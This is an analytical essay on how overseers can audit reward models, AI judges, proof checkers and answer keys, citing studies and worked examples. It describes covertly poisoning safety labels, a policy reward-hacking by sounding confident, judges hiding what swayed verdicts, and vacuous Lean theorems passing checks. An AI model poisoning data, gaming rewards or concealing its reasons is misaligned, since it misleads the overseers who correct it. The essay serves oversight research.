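| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5%, chosen by the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5%, chosen by the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered the safety score to 83.1. Someone with access to the data could do this deliberately, and a developer who monitored only chat performance would not notice.

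Using the ranking to clean the data had a much smaller effect. Deleting the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Some of the improvement may be luck, because these were the best results from five deletion rates and deleting pairs at random could shift the smaller model's score by about a point.

The label reversals are good evidence that the features identify pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. They don't show that the original reward model's scores depend on those features, because Shi and colleagues never changed a feature and scored the answers again. A feature could be active on nearly every safe answer and still not affect the score.

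Their top-ranked feature illustrates why an overseer shouldn't edit a feature based only on its description. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its score of 0.59 means it was at least 3.9 times as active on preferred answers as on rejected ones. Perhaps it responds to any discussion of harm, including refusals that explain why a request is harmful. An overseer who trusted the description might suppress the feature and so penalise those refusals. The ranking avoids this mistake because it uses the data to determine whether each feature is more active on preferred or rejected answers.

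### Biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues changed the internal numbers directly. They worked with five finished reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from OpenAssistant built on a smaller language model called DeBERTa. Their correction requires access to the inside of the model, but their measurements need only the scores, as do the bias searches that edit answers.

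The test for length bias used school maths problems, where a correct answer can be made longer and stay correct. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct one, at about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. The DeBERTa model strongly favoured the long version. The four newer models favoured the short one, and the Allen Institute's model chose the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was short but only 56.2% when it was long. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

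The researchers then measured the effect of hedging by starting answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer began this way, the five models chose it over an incorrect one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. Training a policy on such scores would encourage it to sound certain, whether or not it was right.

### Removing a direction

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues collect the internal lists for two groups of answers, such as long and short correct ones. They average each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$. They then remove some or all of that direction from the internal list of every answer the model scores:

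$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected list $h'$ has nothing left along $p$. They do this at the last step, just before the weight vector, and a little algebra shows what it amounts to:

$$w_r^{\top}h' = \big(w_r - \alpha\,(w_r^{\top}p)\,p\big)^{\top}h$$

For a model with a single weight vector, correcting every answer is the same as editing the weights once. *reward-lens* proposes such an edit as future work. The edit also avoids the problem of redundant blocks, because no later block can restore what it removes.

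Suppose a short incorrect answer scores 3.6 and a long correct one scores 3.0. The short answer has a value of 0.4 along the length direction, the long one has 2.0, and the model's weight on that direction is −0.5. Length therefore lowers the short answer's score by 0.2 and the long one's by 1.0. Removing the direction raises the scores to 3.8 and 4.0, so the correct answer now scores higher.

The table shows how often each real model chose the correct answer before and after the length correction.

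| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8B) | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

The gap between the two versions shrank in all five models, though only slightly in the Llama-based Skywork model. The DeBERTa model now treats long and short answers alike, but it chooses the correct answer less than half the time. Its high score on long answers had come from a bias toward length, and the correction couldn't give it the ability to judge maths.

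The correction for hedging worked even better, reducing the average penalty for a hedged correct answer to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. The corrected models also favored direct answers more often when they had ranked the answers to a question correctly. On a broad set of exam questions, the Llama-based Skywork model had originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version about 99% of the time, even on questions where it had ranked the answers wrongly. After the correction, it did so 65% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 34% when it had not.

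In another test, full removal helped one model and hurt another. The researchers attached a low, medium or high confidence label to answers and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one, where half-strength removal left it unchanged. An overseer would therefore have to tune $\alpha$ separately for each model.

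The direction also contains every consistent difference between the two groups of answers, not just the concept it is named after. *reward-lens* computed directions for several concepts in the same general way and added them to the Skywork model's internal list. Adding either "confidence" or "hedging" raised the score. These should be near opposites, so at least one direction probably captured something else as well.

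### Biases that persisted

Correcting a preference for answers in a particular position helped some models much more than others. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among A, B, C and D on maths questions, the DeBERTa model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions. The correction reduced this to 4.3. It reduced the smallest Skywork model's standard deviation only from 17.2 to 16.0, and did not improve the Llama-based model's.

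Sycophancy was harder to correct. The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction sometimes reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions. On maths questions, removing the direction made the Allen Institute's model worse in both respects. It accepted wrong suggestions 88.7% of the time instead of 75.6%, and on questions it had originally got wrong, it accepted correct suggestions only 27.6% of the time instead of 96.3%.

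The likely reason is that agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with a user who is wrong look much the same inside these models. Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart from the models' internal numbers, but the classifiers' AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers trained to tell long answers from short ones reached 0.84 to 1.00. If both kinds of agreement lie along the same direction, removing that direction takes out the useful kind along with the harmful kind.

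The fifth bias concerns the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, the researchers measured how probable the text was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and checked whether this correlated with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This may be a bias towards a familiar style, or answers typical of that model may simply be better than average. The researchers did not report a correction, and they doubt that removing a single direction could work.

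### The policy may find another bias

Editing a reward model to remove a bias could also damage its general judgment. Fein and colleagues found little sign of this on *RewardBench 2*, where average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction. Their formal test ruled out only losses of more than 5 points, which would be large, but most of the observed changes were much smaller.

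The researchers had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers from a small language model, but did not train a policy with a corrected reward model. On maths problems, the length correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by at most 0.2 points. On general requests, an AI judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected model's choices for four of the five reward models. The exception was the Allen Institute's model, which had gained the most in the earlier length test but whose corrected choices won only 46% of the time.

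Reinforcement learning optimizes more strongly against a reward model than choosing among existing answers does. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from the Llama-based Skywork model, minus a penalty for each token. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
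|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues think that once the policy could no longer gain reward from length, it learned to sound confident, which reward models also score highly. A length penalty also discourages hedging directly, because hedges add words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the penalty harmless. The experiment used a length penalty, and removing a direction instead might have milder effects.

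Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can guarantee that an edit will improve the policy, even if the test has access to the true quality of every answer. In their example, a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, and a developer removes length from the sum. Training on the edited reward model instead of the original changes the policy's average quality by

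$$\Delta J = -\frac{\rho}{\tau}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting policy's answers, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for straying from that policy. Take $\tau = 1$. If the policy's longer answers tend to be worse, with $\rho = -0.5$, the edit raises quality by 0.5. If they tend to be better, with $\rho = 0.5$, it lowers quality by 0.5. The reward model, the edit and every result on the fixed test set are identical in the two cases.

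An overseer therefore has to test an edit on the answers a policy produces. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting policies, whether by training them or by choosing among their answers, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, including Fein and colleagues' work, and found that none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without replacing it with another.

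## AI judges that give reasons

An AI judge's written reasons help an overseer correct the judge only if they are faithful. Researchers can test this by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as a label that says who wrote an answer. If the verdict changes, the written reasons should mention the label.

### The same summaries with different labels

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models as judges, each comparing 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main experiments, the same language model had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have won consistently. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

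The judges first saw the summaries without labels, then with labels attributing summary A to a language model and summary B to a traditional summarising program. In a third condition, the summaries had placebo badges that looked credible but gave no relevant information. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary A when prompted only for a verdict and a brief explanation.

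| Judge | No labels | Source labels | Placebo badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 920 |

The source labels turned a nearly even split into a large majority for every judge, and the placebo badges often did the same. In a fourth condition, the researchers swapped the source labels. According to the main text, the judges hardly followed the swapped labels, but according to the appendix, the swapped labels strongly influenced the judges, so that result is hard to use.

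Tapwal and colleagues give good evidence that labels can change verdicts, but much weaker evidence about how the judges justify them. They looked at cases where the verdict stayed the same after the labels changed, and measured how different the two explanations were on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. But on their scale, 0.75 corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is implausibly low for two short explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. They also checked whether the wording was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Mistral had the highest score, at about 0.43, so even its explanations were closer to the other label slightly more often.

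### Writing down the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies. They first instructed the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, but this made the judges more vulnerable to padding. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, 48% to 70% of the explanations reflected the padding, for example by praising the summary's detail, compared with 30% to 55% under the basic prompt. A list of criteria may give judges more legitimate-sounding reasons to prefer longer summaries.

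The second remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
2. It scores both summaries using only these notes, which it can no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores and justifies the result by referring to the notes.

With this procedure, the judges called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, and adding labels barely changed that. This is much closer to what the two people did. But a judge that nearly always calls a tie is also hard to influence. The paper doesn't report how well this procedure picks a winner when one summary is clearly better.

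A judge may write down the right evidence and still not use it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it, and could give a verdict that favoured neither side. When they gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, in most cases they had listed the opposing evidence themselves. The two open-weight judges did so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example with a judge that could inspect a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, yet it failed the run with a score of 0.70 when it had also read a false assessment from a supposed expert. Without that assessment, the score was 0.99.

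### Causes that the reasons leave out

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI judges mention a label that affects their decisions. The judges were six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now fairly old. They compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. The researchers gave each answer a label with a made-up claim about its origin, such as that it was written in 1950 or in 2025, then swapped the labels within each pair.

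Swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on the factual explanations, and how often Claude 3 Haiku did by 71 points on the stories. Neither judge mentioned the dates in any of its reasons. Qwen3-235B's choices changed by 32 points on the factual explanations and 29 points on the stories. It mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on the factual explanations, but in only 5% on the stories.

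A judge can also mention something that made little difference to its choice. Qwen3-235B referred to the supposed author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the factual explanations, but swapping the ethnicities changed its choices by only 3 points. An overseer who searched the reasons for signs of bias would have found this one, which barely affected the verdicts, and missed the effect of dates on GPT-4o's verdicts.

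In this experiment, as with Tapwal and colleagues' basic prompt, the judge gave its verdict before its reason. A language model writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after the verdict can't have produced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reasoning written before an answer can affect it. The researchers inserted a thought into the reasoning of three models, such as an instruction to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists because he was human and the model hated humans. The models normally included the expected item in over 99% of lists, but after the insertion they included it in only 8% to 26%. When asked why the item was missing, they gave the inserted reason only 1% to 18% of the time. They disclosed milder inserted reasons more often, at 14% to 71%.

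These were not judging tasks, but they suggest that an overseer should have the judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and should read that reasoning rather than ask for an explanation afterwards.

Another test removes the stated reason and checks whether the verdict changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied this test to language models that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that the stated grounds no longer applied. The best ordinary language-model system changed its decision in only 65% of cases. In the rest, there may have been other valid grounds that it did not list, but a doctor who relied on the list would still have been misled about what was keeping the patient out of the trial.

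### How informative the reasons can be

A reason that leaves something out can still be partly right. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They gave models a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed answer to a question, and looked at cases where the model switched to that answer. A single sample of the model's reasoning often didn't mention the professor. But when they took 16 samples from the small model Gemma 3 4B, at least one mentioned the professor in about 90% of these cases. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly increased mentions of the hint when it was in the metadata or formatting.

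GPT-4o may therefore have left the dates out of its explanation partly because the prompt asked for a brief reason. An overseer could request several explanations and test the factors that appear in only some of them, but wouldn't know in advance which explanation to believe.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations help an observer predict a model's other decisions. They had 18 models decide cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each decision. Five other models then predicted the decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

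$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it gains 9 of the possible 30 percentage points, so the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 30%. The models' explanations had an NSG of between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations of the same decisions written by other models, even stronger ones. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own criteria that an outside observer lacks.

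But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, though an overseer who had read only the first explanation would have expected it to let the car continue.

These results concern general decisions rather than grading, although deciding whether a prompt is harmful is a similar task. Together, the studies support using a judge's reasons as suggestions to test with edits, not as a record of what caused the verdict.

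### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges' reasons match the ones people give. They split expert annotators' explanations into separate points and asked 19 models for their five main reasons for each verdict. Another model then counted how many of these points appeared in each model's list. The best judges recovered only about 40% of the human points.

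OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons included almost 50% fewer of the points humans had made. In one example, a user wanted advertisements, limited to 100 characters, for a product called Tips. Both judges chose the right answer. The other answer exceeded the limit and left out the product's name, and o3 gave both faults as reasons. The reasons from o3-mini instead listed the winner's emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters as strengths. Presumably, o3-mini would also have credited an answer that made the same claim falsely.

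Wang and colleagues then trained a judge with a reward that multiplied two scores, one for the correct verdict and one for matching the human reasons. The judge recovered 37% of the points humans made, compared with 25% when trained on verdicts alone. It was 82% accurate on JudgeBench, a difficult test of AI judges, about 7 percentage points higher than with verdict-only training. They also used the judge to train a policy and report a 7% improvement on creative writing.

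Matching human reasons doesn't prove that the judge used them, since it could have learned only to recite the right points. But the higher accuracy and better policy suggest that it learned more.

### Turning verdicts into checkable rules

Reading reasons one at a time doesn't give an overseer a general description of a judge. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, developed two methods that together produce a list of rules. The first, CLoVE, explains single verdicts. Suppose a judge wrongly calls the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" harmful. CLoVE works as follows:

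1. A language model proposes concepts that support each possible verdict, such as distressing imagery for "harmful" and a culinary context for "harmless".
2. A standard method called LIME estimates which words pushed the judge towards each verdict. Here, "cut off" pushed it towards "harmful", and "fish" and "cooking" towards "harmless".
3. Another language model discards any concept that these words don't support.
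4. The remaining concepts form a sentence, such as "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry".

The second method, GloVE, combines many such explanations. It builds a network by linking concepts that appeared on opposite sides of the same explanation. It then groups similar concepts, has a language model suggest names for each group, and chooses the name that the most concepts logically support. Concepts that don't support the name well enough stay separate. After several rounds, GloVE extracts rules such as "harmful IF violent language DESPITE cooking context". Anyone can check a rule by applying it to new prompts and comparing the results with the judge's verdicts.

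Gajcin and colleagues tested the rules on two judges that detect harmful content, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's LlamaGuard. They compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that builds rules from individual words. The table shows how often each set of rules gave the same verdict as the judge.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
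|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

GloVE did much better for Granite Guardian. For LlamaGuard, GELPE's agreement was at least as high on six of the seven datasets, but on three of those it was poor at identifying the prompts the judge labelled harmful. The highest figures are less impressive than they look because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a single rule that labelled everything harmful would match a competent judge almost perfectly. XSTest is more informative because it includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and agreement there was only 74% and 60%.

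### What people understood from the rules

Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether the rules helped people understand a judge. They recruited 18 participants from their own organisation, IBM, and showed one group GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's. Each participant then read ten prompts from XSTest and predicted whether the judge would label each one harmful.

The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups were the same size, that is about two correct answers out of 90. The GloVE group gave higher ratings on every measure of satisfaction, but only the difference in perceived usefulness was significant (p = 0.04). With several ratings and so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

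The researchers say that participants struggled to understand GloVE's rules even though the rules were highly faithful to the judge, and they want to simplify the rules. The rules' inaccuracy is probably part of the problem. On XSTest they matched the two judges only 74% and 60% of the time, so someone who applied them perfectly would still have made many wrong predictions. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either set of rules was better than none.

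### Finding the concepts behind a judge's preferences

Researchers can also look for patterns in a judge's verdicts instead of reading its stated reasons. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) did this in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, using the sparse autoencoder method that Movva and colleagues had applied to human choices. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 27,734 pairs of answers from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. The original raters had judged the same pairs, so the researchers could compare each feature's effect on people and on AI judges.

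Of the 32 features, 18 had descriptions that passed a check on other pairs. They revealed several differences:

- All three judges favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty. People preferred the latter.
- People were more favourable than the judges towards answers that framed a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience rather than emotions and empathy. The gap in win rate was at least 7 percentage points.
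- Fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing it hurt an answer more with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with people, by about 6 points.

GPT-5.1 also chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Some of this gap may reflect a preference about refusals rather than favouritism, because the feature about harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose an OpenAI answer and people didn't.

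As with the human data, these are correlations, and they leave much of the judges' behaviour unexplained. The features improved on guessing by a third to a half as much as a less readable method did.

The researchers also compared GPT-5.1 with Reddit users on legal and academic advice. They report that GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal academic answers and more cautious legal ones. But GPT-5.1 and the users agreed on about 30% of these pairs, below the 50% expected from random choices. Reversing every GPT-5.1 verdict would raise agreement to about 70%, the same as on the main data. Swapped labels could produce this pattern and would reverse the preferences attributed to people, so an overseer should check the labels before acting on these findings.

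### Correcting the judge

An overseer can use findings like these to rewrite the judge's rubric. Gajcin and colleagues give the example of a judge that calls "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" harmful because it is about making a weapon, despite the video game context. The mention of the video game context suggests excluding fictional contexts from the criterion. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether such a change fixes the judge, or whether it would also let through real requests presented as fiction.

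Editing a rubric can change a judge's scores even if the meaning stays the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels without changing their definitions, then converted the scores back to the original scale. Agreement with the original scores fell in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. In 30 of them, the drop exceeded the margin allowed for random variation. After any edit, an overseer should rerun old cases, including ones the edit was not meant to affect.

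Pan and colleagues propose requiring the judge to state the trade-off it used when the rubric doesn't specify which criterion matters more. The overseer can then accept that trade-off or write a different one into the rubric. However, the stated trade-off may not be the one that decided the verdict.

A judge that defers to a supposed expert or to a label may not need a new rubric. If the information is irrelevant, the overseer can remove it from the prompt, which doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction to ignore it. Tapwal and colleagues' judges were close to neutral without labels.

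The overseer can decide when a person should take over cases the judge can't settle reliably. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) treats disagreement between specialised judges as a signal for human review. But judges often make the same mistakes. In Wedgwood and colleagues' main data, each judge agreed with people about 70% of the time and with the other judges about 82% of the time. Two such judges would both differ from the human choice on about 21% of pairs, and each would differ alone on about 9%. Sending people only the pairs on which the judges disagree would therefore miss about 21 of every 30 cases in which a given judge differs from the human rater.

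A judge's internal numbers may help find some of its wrong verdicts. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs in which the better-looking answer is actually worse. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, but a small classifier trained on their internal numbers reached 84.6%. Much of this came from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. With length and other surface features removed, the classifier still reached 68.6%, so the internal numbers contained some information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect. The paper reports that this signal can flag verdicts that are likely to be wrong. However, training the classifier requires human labels, and it had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time.

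### When people revise their criteria

When a person and an AI judge disagree, the person's judgment may need correcting. People need criteria to grade answers, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this "criteria drift". Someone who starts by marking every question about weapons as harmful may change their mind when they reach one about weapons in Minecraft. If the judge had already called that question harmless, the two will then agree without any change to the judge.

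The earlier grades then no longer match the person's criteria, so the overseer should have them redone before using them to test or train a judge. Reviewing only the cases where the person and the judge disagree can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 100 cases and the person changes 10 of those grades. Agreement rises from 70% to 80%. If the person had also reviewed the other 70 cases and changed 10 of those grades, agreement would have stayed at 70%. Including a random sample of the agreed cases in the review would reveal such changes. The person should also regrade without seeing the judge's reasons, which could be persuasive even when the judge is wrong.

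People who have settled on their criteria can still apply them differently. Pan and colleagues studied 2,707 comparisons from the MultiPref dataset, in which people scored answers on separate criteria and chose an overall winner. The winner implied by a rater's own scores contradicted that rater's choice only 0.6% of the time, but the winner implied by other raters' average scores contradicted it 28.8% of the time. Changing the weights in the judge's rubric would not resolve these disagreements, because the raters differ about how well each answer meets the criteria. The overseer would have to give the raters clearer definitions and examples, or decide whose assessment the judge should follow.

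## Proof checkers, tests and answer keys

Verifiers avoid some of these disagreements because they apply a fixed standard. An AI judge's written reasons may not be its actual reasons for a verdict, but an overseer can read the formal statement, answer key or test suite that a verifier applies. But whoever wrote that standard may have made a mistake.

### What a proof checker leaves to the reader

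Lean is a programming language in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematical proofs. A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the definitions, earlier results and a few basic axioms. The overseer has to understand what the statement means but doesn't have to follow the proof.

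Proof checkers can save a lot of reading. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI published ten results on 1 August 2026 in 249 pages, with a Lean proof of each. Someone who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the arguments and concentrate on the ten statements and their definitions.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published a month later, shows why the statement deserves attention. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* summarises the result as showing that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the flow stops being smooth, in finite time. More precisely, OpenAI proved statements C and D of the official problem, both of which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The force is essential, since a fluid at rest stays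 at rest unless something pushes it. Someone who read only the summary might think OpenAI had settled the question for a fluid with no outside force. Rerunning the Lean check, which anyone can do, wouldn't correct that misunderstanding.

### A theorem that means something else

A small slip in a formal statement can change its meaning completely. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is an invented attempt to state and prove it in Lean:

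```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (even : Even n) (big : n > 2) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, 0, fun zero_prime => absurd zero_prime Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

The arrows mean "if … then", where the author should have written "and". The theorem therefore says that for every such $n$ there are numbers $p$ and $q$ which add up to $n$ *if they are both prime*. The proof picks 0 for both. Since 0 is not prime, the condition is false and the statement is automatically true. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem is not Goldbach's conjecture.

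A one-line proof of a centuries-old open problem should make an overseer suspicious. A more reliable check is to try the statement on a case where it should fail. Suppose a proof claims to show that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the same proof still works when "even" is changed to "odd", something is wrong, because 11 is not the sum of two primes.

This kind of error is a particular risk when a language model translates the mathematics into Lean. A wrong translation is often much easier to prove than the right one, so a system that tries many translations and keeps the ones it can prove will tend to keep such errors.

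Axioms and definitions need checking too. The P versus NP problem is, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The developer of Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* presents it as a machine-verified proof that the answer is no, but Arthanari (2026), in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*, presents one that the answer is yes, so at least one must be wrong. Mintpath's package has no steps marked "sorry", Lean's word for a missing proof, but it adds two axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. The developer describes both axioms as classical results, so a reader would have to check that the formal versions match the published ones.

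Either project could also have defined P or NP in a way subtly different from the usual meaning. This is easy to do because complexity theory is messy to formulate technically, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). The documentation for a more careful project, *P vs NP* (2026), labels the project's key premise "UNPROVED" and its result as conditional on that premise.

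The people who run Lean's public leaderboard for formal proofs review each proposed problem before adding it and use software to verify the solutions.

### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key is easier to read than a formal statement, but to check that the answers are right, the overseer has to solve the problems or find someone who can.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from experts. They converted formulas into numerical answers wherever they could, because an AI judge comparing formulas might have made mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of the 50 right.

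Astra's score was lower at first because several more of its answers did not match the key. The researchers examined these answers closely and consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the experts had corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in every case. Chandra and colleagues don't report how many cases there were. If there were five, Astra's score would have risen from 88% to 98% without any change to its answers.

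After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two other problems were ambiguous because their prompts left some conventions open. One asked for a series for π without fixing a parameter called $N$. The researchers widened the answer key to accept $N=1$ and $N=2$, the values that models had chosen, and recommend checking by hand any answer that uses another value.

Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem that required finding a differential equation to reproduce a given curve. An answer key doesn't suit this problem because many equations could fit. The researchers would have accepted any equation that gave a good visual match, but no model found one.

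Like regrading only the cases where a person and an AI judge disagree, this process misses any mistake that the model and the answer key share. Shared mistakes are probably rare because the answers are hard to guess. But some of the experts used AI tools to help solve their problems, and a model could make the same mistake as one of those tools.

### Auditing six physics benchmarks

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found similar problems on a larger scale. From four benchmarks, they collected 250 questions on which the original grader had rejected every attempt in an audit run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They then had physicists work out what was at fault.

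| Benchmark | Flawed question or key | Correct answer rejected by the grader | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections, or about 5%, were due to errors by the model. The middle column shows that the program comparing an answer with the key can fail even when the key is right. In one PHYBench problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two expressions are equal, but the model got no credit because the grader compares their form.

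Some errors in the keys were easy to spot. An HLE-Physics question asks for the value of

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}$$

where the angles are between stars as an observer sees them. The key gave $-\sqrt{2}$. A cosine is never greater than 1, so this ratio can't be negative, and an overseer could have rejected the key without solving the problem. The correct answer is $2-\sqrt{2}$, and the worked solution had gone wrong only in the final arithmetic.

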